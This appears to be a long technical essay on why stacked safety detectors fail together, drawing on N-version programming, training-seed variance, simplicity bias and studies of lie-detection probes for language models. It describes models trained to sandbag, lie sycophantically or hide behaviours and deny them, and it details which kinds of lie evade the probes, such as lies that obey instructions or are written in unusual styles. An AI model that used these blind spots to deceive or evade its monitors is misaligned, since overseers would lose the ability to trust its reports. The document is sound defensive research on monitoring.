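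A further objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. A voting system could detect such a disagreement and take no action. Knight and Leveson replied that failing to produce a required output is also a failure. The objection matters little for detectors, because two detectors that miss the same target case always give the same verdict.

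The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. A group led by Eckhardt reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that work. The reply does not establish how strongly the failures of professional teams would correlate on a large system, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

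### Programs written by language models

N-version programming was rare because writing the same software several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models set up to write and test programs on their own. They gave the agents the original specification and generated 69 programs using 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

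On a million random inputs, two or more of the agents' 48 programs failed together 429 times, which is 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio for the students' programs in 1986 was higher, at almost ten, but the voting results suggest that the agents' failures were more correlated than the students'. Voting in groups of three reduced the agents' average failures from 387 for a single program to 131, a factor of three, compared with a factor of about 17 in 1986.

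The two results are compatible because the count of 429 includes every input on which at least two programs failed, whether two or forty. A vote among three programs can go wrong only if at least two of them fail. For the average group of three to fail 131 times on just 429 inputs, a large share of the 48 programs must have failed together on many of those inputs. In the model's terms, a few inputs were very hard. Ron and colleagues traced many of the coincident failures to parts of the specification that were particularly difficult or ambiguous.

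One specification is limited evidence about language models in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems, using five languages and three ways of writing the prompt. For each pair of solutions to a problem, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if each solution's failures were spread randomly across the tests. They analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, because edge cases are harder for all the models and would otherwise create some correlation. Solutions still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

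They also measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivers. The possible benefit is the reliability a group would have if its members failed independently, minus the members' average reliability. Groups of three achieved 43% of it and groups of five 44%. Five-way voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which implies that independent failures would have given roughly 0.95.

In the same study, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible benefit when all the solutions in a group came from one model. Mixing models improved on that, while changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less. Even between different models, though, the covariance was still clearly positive. Littlewood and Miller's better-than-independent case remains possible in theory, but none of these results come near it.

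Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code by hand and found that solutions with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. The same was true of two of the 1986 programs. Both had the straight-line mistake, which made one fail on 231 inputs and the other on 37 of those same inputs. Programs that fail at different rates, or mostly on different tests, may still share a weakness that other inputs could expose in both.

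### What makes a case hard

In the Eckhardt and Lee model, a case's difficulty, θ, is the rate at which versions fail on it. The model doesn't explain why they fail, which makes it very general but also means that nobody can calculate θ for a new case by inspecting the case.

θ is hard even to estimate for conventional software. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this would take many independently developed versions, far more than any project could pay for. Estimating it is easier for detectors, because developers can often repeat a training run cheaply. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, trained 100 probes of each type, so one can count how many miss each case. But the result applies only to that training recipe, because θ depends on how the versions are made. A case that all 100 probes miss might be easy for a detector that uses different training data or a different kind of input.

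A high θ can have different causes. The answer about "food flavorings" is hard for a classifier that doesn't receive the user's request. More training examples may not help it much, so a second detector needs a different input. The friendly phishing note is hard because the training messages included nothing like it, so a second detector needs different training examples.

Testing can also miss the errors that detectors share. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may most easily catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer, while common misconceptions go undetected. People who write tests may have the same misconceptions as people who write programs. If so, fixing the errors that tests find would improve each version but raise the proportion of its remaining failures that it has in common with other versions. The same could happen when developers correct several detectors against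 the same test set.

Separating difficulty from other causes is hard even with good data. Yang attributed from 31.8% to 61.8% of the correlation between language-model judges to shared difficulty, depending on how he measured difficulty and what he counted as a miss. The rest does not necessarily come from a common mechanism such as similar training, because no measure of difficulty captures all of its effect.

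## Why detectors that agree on training data disagree on new cases

Detectors A and B in the phishing example were trained on the same six messages, but one learned to respond to links and the other to urgent wording. This is an example of underspecification, where several classifiers fit the data equally well and arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, determine which one a run produces.

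### What training leaves open

A hypothetical, simplified linear version of the two detectors illustrates the mechanism. Let L be 1 if a message contains a link and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be 1 if it uses urgent wording and 0 if it doesn't. Each detector computes the score w_L·L + w_U·U and raises an alarm if the score is above 0.5. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until phishing messages score 1 and harmless ones score 0.

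L and U are equal in every training message, so a phishing message scores w_L + w_U, and training brings this sum to 1. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, because both features contributed equally to the error. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its initial value.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (links, urgency) | 0.4, −0.4 | −0.3, 0.3 |
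| Final weights (links, urgency) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Phishing with a link and urgent wording | 1.0, alarm | 1.0, alarm |
| Phishing with a link only | 0.9, alarm | 0.2, **miss** |
| Phishing with urgent wording only | 0.1, **miss** | 0.8, alarm |

The same thing happens with thousands of features. Each training step adds multiples of training examples to the weights, so the weights can move only in directions those examples span. If a new case has a component outside those directions, its score depends partly on the starting weights, which training left unchanged there. Held-out messages from the same source can't reveal the problem, because both runs give each message the same score.

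Neural networks are more complicated because they learn their features as well as the weights on them. Both the starting weights and the order of the training examples can affect what they learn. Real data also rarely leave a direction completely unconstrained. More often, two features almost always occur together, and the few exceptions have little influence on training.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case of this in genetics. Linear models can predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants, but many variants are nearly always inherited together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. The researchers built 1,000 models, each with a different choice of variants from these groups. The models did about equally well on British people in a large health database.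 On other participants their accuracy varied far more, and a model's rank among the British participants barely predicted its rank among the others (rank correlation 0.135).

### How much chance differences can help

Suppose that what every training run learns contributes 1 to the score of a new target case, and each run adds its own random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector raises an alarm if the total is above 0, so it misses the case when its random amount is below −1, which happens in 16% of runs. For this case, multiplying the miss rates of detectors from separate runs correctly gives the probability that they all miss it, which is 2.5% for two detectors and 0.4% for three.

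It stops working once the cases differ in how novel they are. Let half of the target cases have no random part, so that they always score 1 and no detector misses them:

| | Novel half | Familiar half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector misses | 15.9% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Two detectors both miss | 2.5% | 0% | 1.26% |
| Product of the two miss rates | 2.5% | 0% | 0.63% |

Over all cases, the joint miss rate is exactly twice the product of the miss rates. It would be ten times the product if only a tenth of the cases were novel, and a hundred times if only a hundredth were. The detectors themselves are as independent as before, and the discrepancy arises because cases vary in difficulty, as in the Eckhardt and Lee model. It is easy to overlook because φ is only about 0.09 in the table's example.

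The 16% is a share of training runs, not of cases. If a family of attacks all differ from the training data in the same direction, the random amount will be about the same for all of them, so each detector will miss either nearly all of the family or nearly none of it. An operator who trains two detectors then has a 2.5% chance that both will miss nearly all of the family.

### Fifty image classifiers

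The classic experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used models that are small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, artificially damaged versions, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

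| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably correlate with accuracy on any kind of damaged image, so nobody could have used it to pick the best copy for damaged images in advance.

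Despite the seemingly small spread on ObjectNet, two copies gave different labels to 51% of its images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the same categories. Copies of a larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million other images, differed less often, on 25% and 9% respectively.

The 51% disagreement rate overstates how well two copies could make up for each other's mistakes, because with many categories, two copies can disagree and both be wrong. They also made many of the same mistakes. They agreed on 49% of the images, but an average copy was right on only 26%, so a typical pair must have given the same wrong label to at least 23% of the images.

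The study also found that seeds affect which shortcuts a model uses. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted the model to use. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version (trained it further on a specific task) 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the task. But they differed in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched the actual share of women in those professions, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

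### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data from the training source. McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that uses the shortcut will predict that it does. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, and from 4% to 76% on a construction with a prepositional phrase.

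Copies whose accuracy varies this much wouldn't necessarily work well together. A copy with 0% accuracy gets every swapped pair wrong, so combining it with the 66% copy adds nothing. McCoy and colleagues don't report how the other copies' errors on these pairs overlapped.

All 100 copies, each from a separate training run, failed on one construction, the passive. Given a sentence such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", the model has to recognise that the student didn't stop the doctor. Every copy scored between 0% and 4%.

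The copies also made many of the same errors on familiar data. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out examples, although each was wrong on about 16%. With so little disagreement, one copy must also have been wrong on more than three quarters of the examples the other got wrong. All 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, though some of those 526 arguably have incorrect labels.

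Later analysis suggests that accidents of training led each model to one of a small number of strategies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 copies fall into one group that uses sentence structure and another that treats a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. The final weights of the two groups lie in separate "basins", regions of good solutions separated by worse ones. Two detectors from the same basin would probably share many misses, like two link detectors in the phishing example. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar split in image models that judge whether two shapes are the same. With the best training set, four of five seeds gave nearly perfect accuracy on new kinds of object, and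 the fifth did much worse.

### Seeds in recent language models and safety classifiers

Few people have repeated these experiments with large language models, which *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes to the cost of fine-tuning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) covers the closest equivalent. Its main claim is that identically trained models are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. It also cites Hughes and colleagues, who found that prompts follow a similar order of difficulty across different models. Both can be true, since some jailbreaks may work on most models while chance determines whether the others work.

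Published results for safety classifiers mostly cover average scores, which are quite stable. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, generally varied little over three seeds, including on test sets from sources the classifier had not trained on. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) varied the training examples instead, drawing four random subsets of each size. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.016 with 500 examples and 0.005 with 5,000, which fits the idea that chance affects results less when there is more training data.

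*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) separates two effects of the seed. The macro effect is how much average scores vary across seeds, and the micro effect is how consistently models from different seeds give the same prediction for the same input. The joint miss rate depends on the micro effect, but the studies of safety classifiers above report only the macro effect. Models with similar average scores can still behave differently. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), an older study of toxicity classifiers, one model's accuracy (averaged over the two classes) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while a measure of how unequally it treated different groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

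Detectors can also disagree because the same threshold makes some stricter than others. *TRACE* (2026) reports three runs of a detector for harmful model output, each with a new seed and a new split of the data. The runs ranked harmful text above harmless text almost equally well, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 on the usual measure, which has a maximum of 1. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false alarm rate on one dataset averaged 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. Two such detectors may differ mainly in strictness, so comparing their misses is informative only after setting each threshold to give the same false alarm rate.

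Chance in training can affect how models behave where their data has gaps, and the clearest recent sign of this comes from image generators, not detectors. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares generators trained on data in which 1.21% of images were unsafe with generators trained on data with no unsafe images, using five training seeds for each. The training seed accounted for 6% of the variance in how often the generators produced unsafe images when the data included some unsafe images, and 55% when it included none. The total variance was also larger when it included none. This is what we would expect from underspecification, although two of the five seeds were responsible for most of the effect.

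### Evidence that seeds matter less than they seem to

Differences in test accuracy between runs may be noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With the longest training, the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart on the test set. But when he split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. He estimates that the runs' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images had a standard deviation of just 0.03 points.

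Jordan's result is consistent with the earlier studies but limits what can be concluded from them. In a further experiment on 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, he again found a true standard deviation of about 0.03 points on ordinary photographs, but 0.18 to 0.26 points on three collections that differed from the training data. On the collection of sketches, about 50 runs would be enough to find two that differ by more than one point. He could not explain why the spread grows on unfamiliar images, though underspecification is the obvious candidate.

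Equally accurate training runs can make different errors, and a tiny difference at the start of training is enough to produce almost all of the usual disagreement. Jordan took pairs of runs with the same seed and, at the start of one run, multiplied a single weight by 1.001. After long training, the two classifiers disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for runs with different seeds.

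We can estimate how much this disagreement helps a layered defence. Jordan proves an earlier result by Jiang and colleagues about classifiers that are well calibrated as a group. For example, of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats. For such classifiers, the share of cases on which two runs disagree equals the share p that one run gets wrong. Detectors have only two verdicts, so when two disagree, exactly one is wrong. Each detector's errors therefore split evenly, with p/2 of all cases where it alone is wrong and p/2 where both are wrong.

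Under these conditions, a second run is right on only half of the cases that the first gets wrong. With a 5% error rate, both are wrong on 2.5% of cases, ten times as many as if their errors were independent. The calculation counts misses and false alarms together, and calibration holds only approximately, on data like the training data. It still suggests that retraining with a new seed is a weak way to add a layer against familiar kinds of attack. (Jordan does describe errors as "approximately independent", but he means that a run's error on one image tells us almost nothing about its errors on other images.)

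Networks can vary in provable robustness as well as accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and ten to recognise frost in images of Mars. They stopped each run once it reached a set accuracy, to keep the networks nearly equal in accuracy. They then used a program to try to prove, for 100 images per network, that no pixel change below a certain size could alter the network's answer. At one size, the proof succeeded for 54% of the digit images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks.

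Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half to test whether the random seeds that gave more robust networks on one half also did so on the other. The correlation between halves was 97% to 99% for digits, but ranged from 31% to 83% for Mars images, depending on the size of the pixel changes. The low figures may be mostly noise, since there were only ten networks and 50 images in each half. The digit result is harder to dismiss as noise, and suggests real differences in robustness that didn't show up in the accuracy figures. An operator who found such differences would have reason to replace the weak networks, not just combine them with strong ones.

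### When a second training run helps

Chance differences between training runs help a stack on cases where the data don't determine the response and each run arrives at one independently. Even when the data leave the response open, all the runs can arrive at the same one. In the linear example, this would happen if every run started with both weights at zero, because every run would then end with both weights at 0.5. Real training runs can also share a starting point, as McCoy's copies of BERT did, or a preference for simple features.

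Sometimes the training data, rather than chance, determines which features a detector relies on. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so a model that used them would score better on held-out images, and training would push every run towards using them.

The random-direction example can show how much a partly shared response weakens a layered defence. Suppose all the cases are novel, and all runs now share part of the random amount, with the shared part varying from case to case. The last column covers harmless novel cases, which score −1 plus a random amount of the same kind.

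| Share of the random variance common to all runs | One detector misses | Two both miss | Three all miss | Harmless cases stopped by two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 29% |
| Half | 15.9% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 25% |
| All | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 16% |

If three detectors share half their variance, the third stops a little under half of what the first two let through. If their errors were independent, it would stop 84%.

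Detectors that fill the gaps in different ways also raise false alarms on different harmless cases, as the last column shows. Two fully independent detectors would together stop 29% of the harmless novel cases, almost twice as many as one detector. If an operator averaged the two scores instead, the miss and false alarm rates would both be 7.9%, because the independent random amounts in the scores partly cancel out.

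## How an unrepresentative training set makes detectors fail together

Chance determines how a detector responds only where its training data don't settle the response. Often the data strongly favour one response, and if that response is wrong, detectors from separate runs will all make the same mistake. This can happen because the training set lacks a kind of case, contains a shortcut that matches every label, or has systematically wrong labels.

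### Missing cases, shortcuts and wrong labels

None of the six training messages in the phishing example was a friendly note with no link and no deadline. In the linear version, such a note has L = 0 and U = 0, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are, and every run misses it. A new seed changes only the weights, so it can't help this detector. A new seed could help if the detector had another feature that never appeared in training, such as a request for bank details. The weight on that feature would keep its random starting value, so some runs would happen to flag a note that contained it. A new architecture helps only if it responds to something in the note that the old one ignores. Adding friendly phishing notes to the training data addresses the problem directly.

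The links in those six messages are a shortcut, and a detector that relies on them misses phishing without links. Retraining with a new seed helps if some runs learn a different feature, and changing the architecture helps if the new one tends to learn other features. More messages from the same source don't help, because the phishing ones would all have links too. The developers need messages in which having a link doesn't predict the label, such as phishing without links and harmless messages with them.

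Suppose the labellers mark every message that seems to come from a bank as harmless, although some are forged. A detector that fits these labels learns to let forged bank messages through. Retraining on the same labels, or on new messages labelled by the same rule, reproduces the error, and a more capable architecture may reproduce it more closely. The usual held-out test hides the problem because its labels contain the same error, so each miss scores as correct. Random labelling mistakes do less damage because they largely cancel out with enough examples.

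| Flaw in the training set | Does a new seed remove the overlap? | Does a new architecture? | Does new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of case is missing | Sometimes, if chance determines the response | Sometimes, if it responds to other features | Yes, with examples of the missing kind |
| A shortcut matches every label | Only in runs that don't adopt the shortcut | Only if it prefers other features | Yes, with cases where shortcut and label differ |
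| Labels are systematically wrong | No | Rarely | Only with corrected labels |

### A shortcut that each detector may adopt

Suppose each trained detector learns a particular shortcut with probability q, and a detector that learns it misses every target case that lacks it. If separate training runs are independent in this respect, three detectors all learn the shortcut with probability q³.

| q | Three detectors all miss the cases without the shortcut | Detectors needed to bring this below 1% |
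|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 90 |

Each percentage is the probability of building a bad stack, because a finished stack misses either all the cases without the shortcut or none of them. The operator could find out which kind they have by testing it on a modest number of such cases.

Suppose 10% of target cases lack the shortcut, each detector misses such a case with probability q, and every detector catches the rest. At q = 0.5, one detector misses 5% of target cases on average and three together miss 1.25%, so the extra detectors remove three quarters of the misses. At q = 0.95, adding two detectors lowers the average only from 9.5% to 8.6%. In the Eckhardt and Lee model, q is the difficulty θ of a case without the shortcut. A learning algorithm that strongly prefers the shortcut makes those cases hard for every detector it produces.

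### Simplicity bias

Two features may predict the label equally well but differ in how easy they are to learn. Standard training tends to produce a detector that relies on the simpler one. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and it is the main reason to expect a high q.

In the best-known demonstration, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, each example had 50 features, and every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. For one feature, a single cut separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in five bands, so the boundary needed four pieces.

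Each image in a second dataset had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The digit was always zero for a car and one for a truck, so a network could learn to recognise either the digit or the vehicle.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a network relied on by shuffling a feature's values across examples, so that it no longer carried information about the label. The networks did no better than chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the complex features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. A network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones still used only the simple one.

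Changing the architecture didn't help. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the single-cut feature, and four standard image classifiers all relied on the digit. The networks did learn the complex features once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one. GoogLeNet, one of the four image classifiers, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

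The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less predictive than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones 100%. The networks were right on about 95% of test examples, although they had reached 100% without the simple feature.

Ensembles combine the outputs of several separately trained networks, much as a stack combines several detectors. Shah and colleagues found that averaging improved results slightly on these datasets, but the ensemble remained completely insensitive to the complex features. Because q was close to 1, q³ was too. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by pooling several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, not by adding complex ones such as shape.

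It is unclear how far this applies to real data. Shah and colleagues present the wider claim as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because features are easier to define there. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than modern detectors. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group of cases is more complex for the model than another.

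The 100 copies of BERT in the previous section relied on the word-overlap shortcut to very different degrees, which suggests that q can be well below 1 on real language. But all 100 did badly on passive sentences, so one dataset can produce both a weakness that varies between runs and one that every run shares.

### Lie detectors and kinds of lie they did not train on

Lie detectors for language models are probably the best current example of these problems. In most of this research, a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model believes. Researchers usually infer that belief by asking the model the same question in a neutral setting. To create training examples, they have to get models to lie, and each method produces one kind of lie and leaves its own traces in the data.

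The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank honest answers as more suspicious than lies. The studies mostly report AUROC for each type of lie, so readers can see when two detectors are weak on the same type, but not how many individual lies both would miss.

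In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on types of lie absent from the detectors' training data. Working with Anthropic, they collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. The lies included factual lies told under pressure, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the model's own belief) and sandbagging (hiding an ability). The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the lie types to answer whether the models had lied, and kept the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

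The detectors in this study failed partly on the same type of lie. Those trained on other types could barely detect sandbagging. But detectors trained on one form of claimed inability, in tasks with ASCII text, worked well on another, deliberately weak chess. A stack of detectors with no training on claimed inability would share a large blind spot, and adding one detector trained on a related example might cover much of it.

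*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives similar evidence for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's own probes and probes from earlier work failed on the same two types of lie, sycophantic lies and lies told where the prompt inverts what counts as an expected answer. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the probes trained on narrower sets had missed it.

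Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers a wider range of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes four of its subsets. In one, the model must convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it denies knowing the user's gender. The other two put it in a harmful context, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and test whether it misstates facts or its own knowledge.

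*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that a probe and a detector based on answer probabilities both performed close to chance in many Liars' Bench settings. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether the two failed in the same settings.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, also ran their own tests on models trained to lie. They fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, reason about it privately and deny it when asked. One model, for instance, deliberately did badly at mathematics. The detectors had been trained only on lies that models were prompted to tell, so their training data included no lies that came from fine-tuning.

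The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers let through. Guessing again scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained on facts stated under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, trained on answers to that follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
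| Unrelated Questions, which uses the probabilities of yes and no answers to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three detectors did worse on the models trained to lie, but apparently for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instead prompted an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, the Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions detector were still near chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. The first two seem to have trouble with this style of lying in general, and the third with the effects of fine-tuning. A fourth detector, a language-model judge that could read the models' private reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples where that reasoning revealed the model's belief.

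Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it raised alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. If false alarms stayed that rare on the test questions, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching about 5% of lies, and 0.50 about 1%. If one detector had each of those rates, at least 94% of the lies would get past both, whatever caused the misses. Lower thresholds would catch more lies, since AUROC fell less sharply, to 0.75 for both probes and 0.62 for the Unrelated Questions detector, but they would also raise more false alarms.

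### Shortcuts in lie-detection data

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of separately built lie detectors. They rebuilt eight probes from earlier research, plus a chat version of one of them, and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B. They built three datasets for this, each reversing a relationship that usually holds between truth and something else.

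In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one. The persona test has the model play a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to express that belief. In the compliance test, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

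| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts under "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts under "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
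| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same conversation | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Eight of the nine probes fell below chance on the compliance test. They ranked lies told in line with instructions as more honest than truths told against instructions, so stacking them would do very little against lies that follow instructions. The ninth probe is hard to use as a backup because it ranks lies as more honest than truths on other tests, including the persona test.

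In the other two columns, by contrast, the probe trained on true and false replies did poorly on likelihood and perfectly on persona, while the probe trained on statements in a chat did the reverse, though less extremely. Each probe could compensate for the other's errors on those tests, but neither would help with compliance.

The two rows about facts under instructions come close to a test of changing the method while keeping the data the same. Their training sets were almost identical, but one group derived its probe from the main direction of variation between paired activations, and the other fitted a standard classifier. The two probes had different results on the persona test, but both scored well below chance on compliance.

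Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from the language model itself. Developers train models to be honest and to follow instructions, so lying may come to resemble disobedience in the model's activations. If so, probes that unrelated groups train on the same model would all learn the same shortcut, using disobedience as a proxy for lying, unless their training data happened to separate the two.

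Probes can also learn a shortcut from the way researchers produce lies. If every truthful example follows a prompt to be honest and every lie follows a prompt to deceive, a probe can score well by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this with prompts to play characters such as flat-earthers. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90 when a neutral prompt came before true answers and the character prompt came before false ones, but only 0.33 when the character prompt came before both.

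### Lies with the wrong label

It is hard to label lies correctly. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a statement as sycophantic if the model's answer moved towards the user's opinion. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and this rule counted every random change in the user's direction as a lie. After a language model checked the examples against fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed, including 46% for one form of sycophancy. Detectors trained on the original labels could all learn to detect agreement rather than lying.

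Using several labellers doesn't necessarily solve this. Hopkins and colleagues compared five language-model judges with a human annotator. On explanations that hid the real reason for an answer, a majority vote of the judges agreed with the human 70% of the time, no more often than three of the judges did individually. This is weak evidence because there were only ten examples, but it is what we would expect if the judges make similar mistakes.

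*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), a study of probes on Gemma 3 models, has a similar problem. Between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive contained correct answers, because the model had ignored the instruction to lie. The probes detected these examples as reliably as real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both, so they had probably learned to recognise the instruction. Other probes trained on the same labels would also detect the instruction, and all of them might miss a lie the model told without being instructed to.

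Errors in test labels can also make detectors falsely appear to fail together. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to say it automatically. If the statement is wrongly labelled a lie, every detector that correctly doesn't flag it is scored as missing the same case, which raises the measured φ.

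### When more varied data help

Adding data doesn't automatically remove a shared failure. In von Klinski and colleagues' comparison, the probe trained on true and false replies had by far the largest training set (129,776 responses) but the lowest score on compliance. They got much better results from a small change to a set of simple true and false statements. They added one more topic and included questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that the lie is both the obedient answer and the likely one.

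The resulting probe scored 1.00 on all three tests. This was expected for likelihood and compliance, because the researchers had designed the training data to make those shortcuts fail. A better sign is its score of 0.98 on lies by flat-earthers and similar characters, where the same prompt came before true and false answers. The best earlier probe scored 0.90 on those lies. Some shortcuts surely remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the characters' lies.

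In Kumar's study of writing styles, more varied training data improved detection, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. Probes with nearly perfect scores on ordinary answers did badly when the model wrote like a pirate, a robot or Shakespeare. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, average AUROC over eight styles was 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. However, the second experiment also used a different layer of the model, where the probe averaged 0.921 on the same four styles even without the added training data. The varied data therefore account for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983, and the choice of layer accounts for much of the rest. The style experiments used one probe per model, so they don't show whether two detectors of the same model would fail on the same styles.

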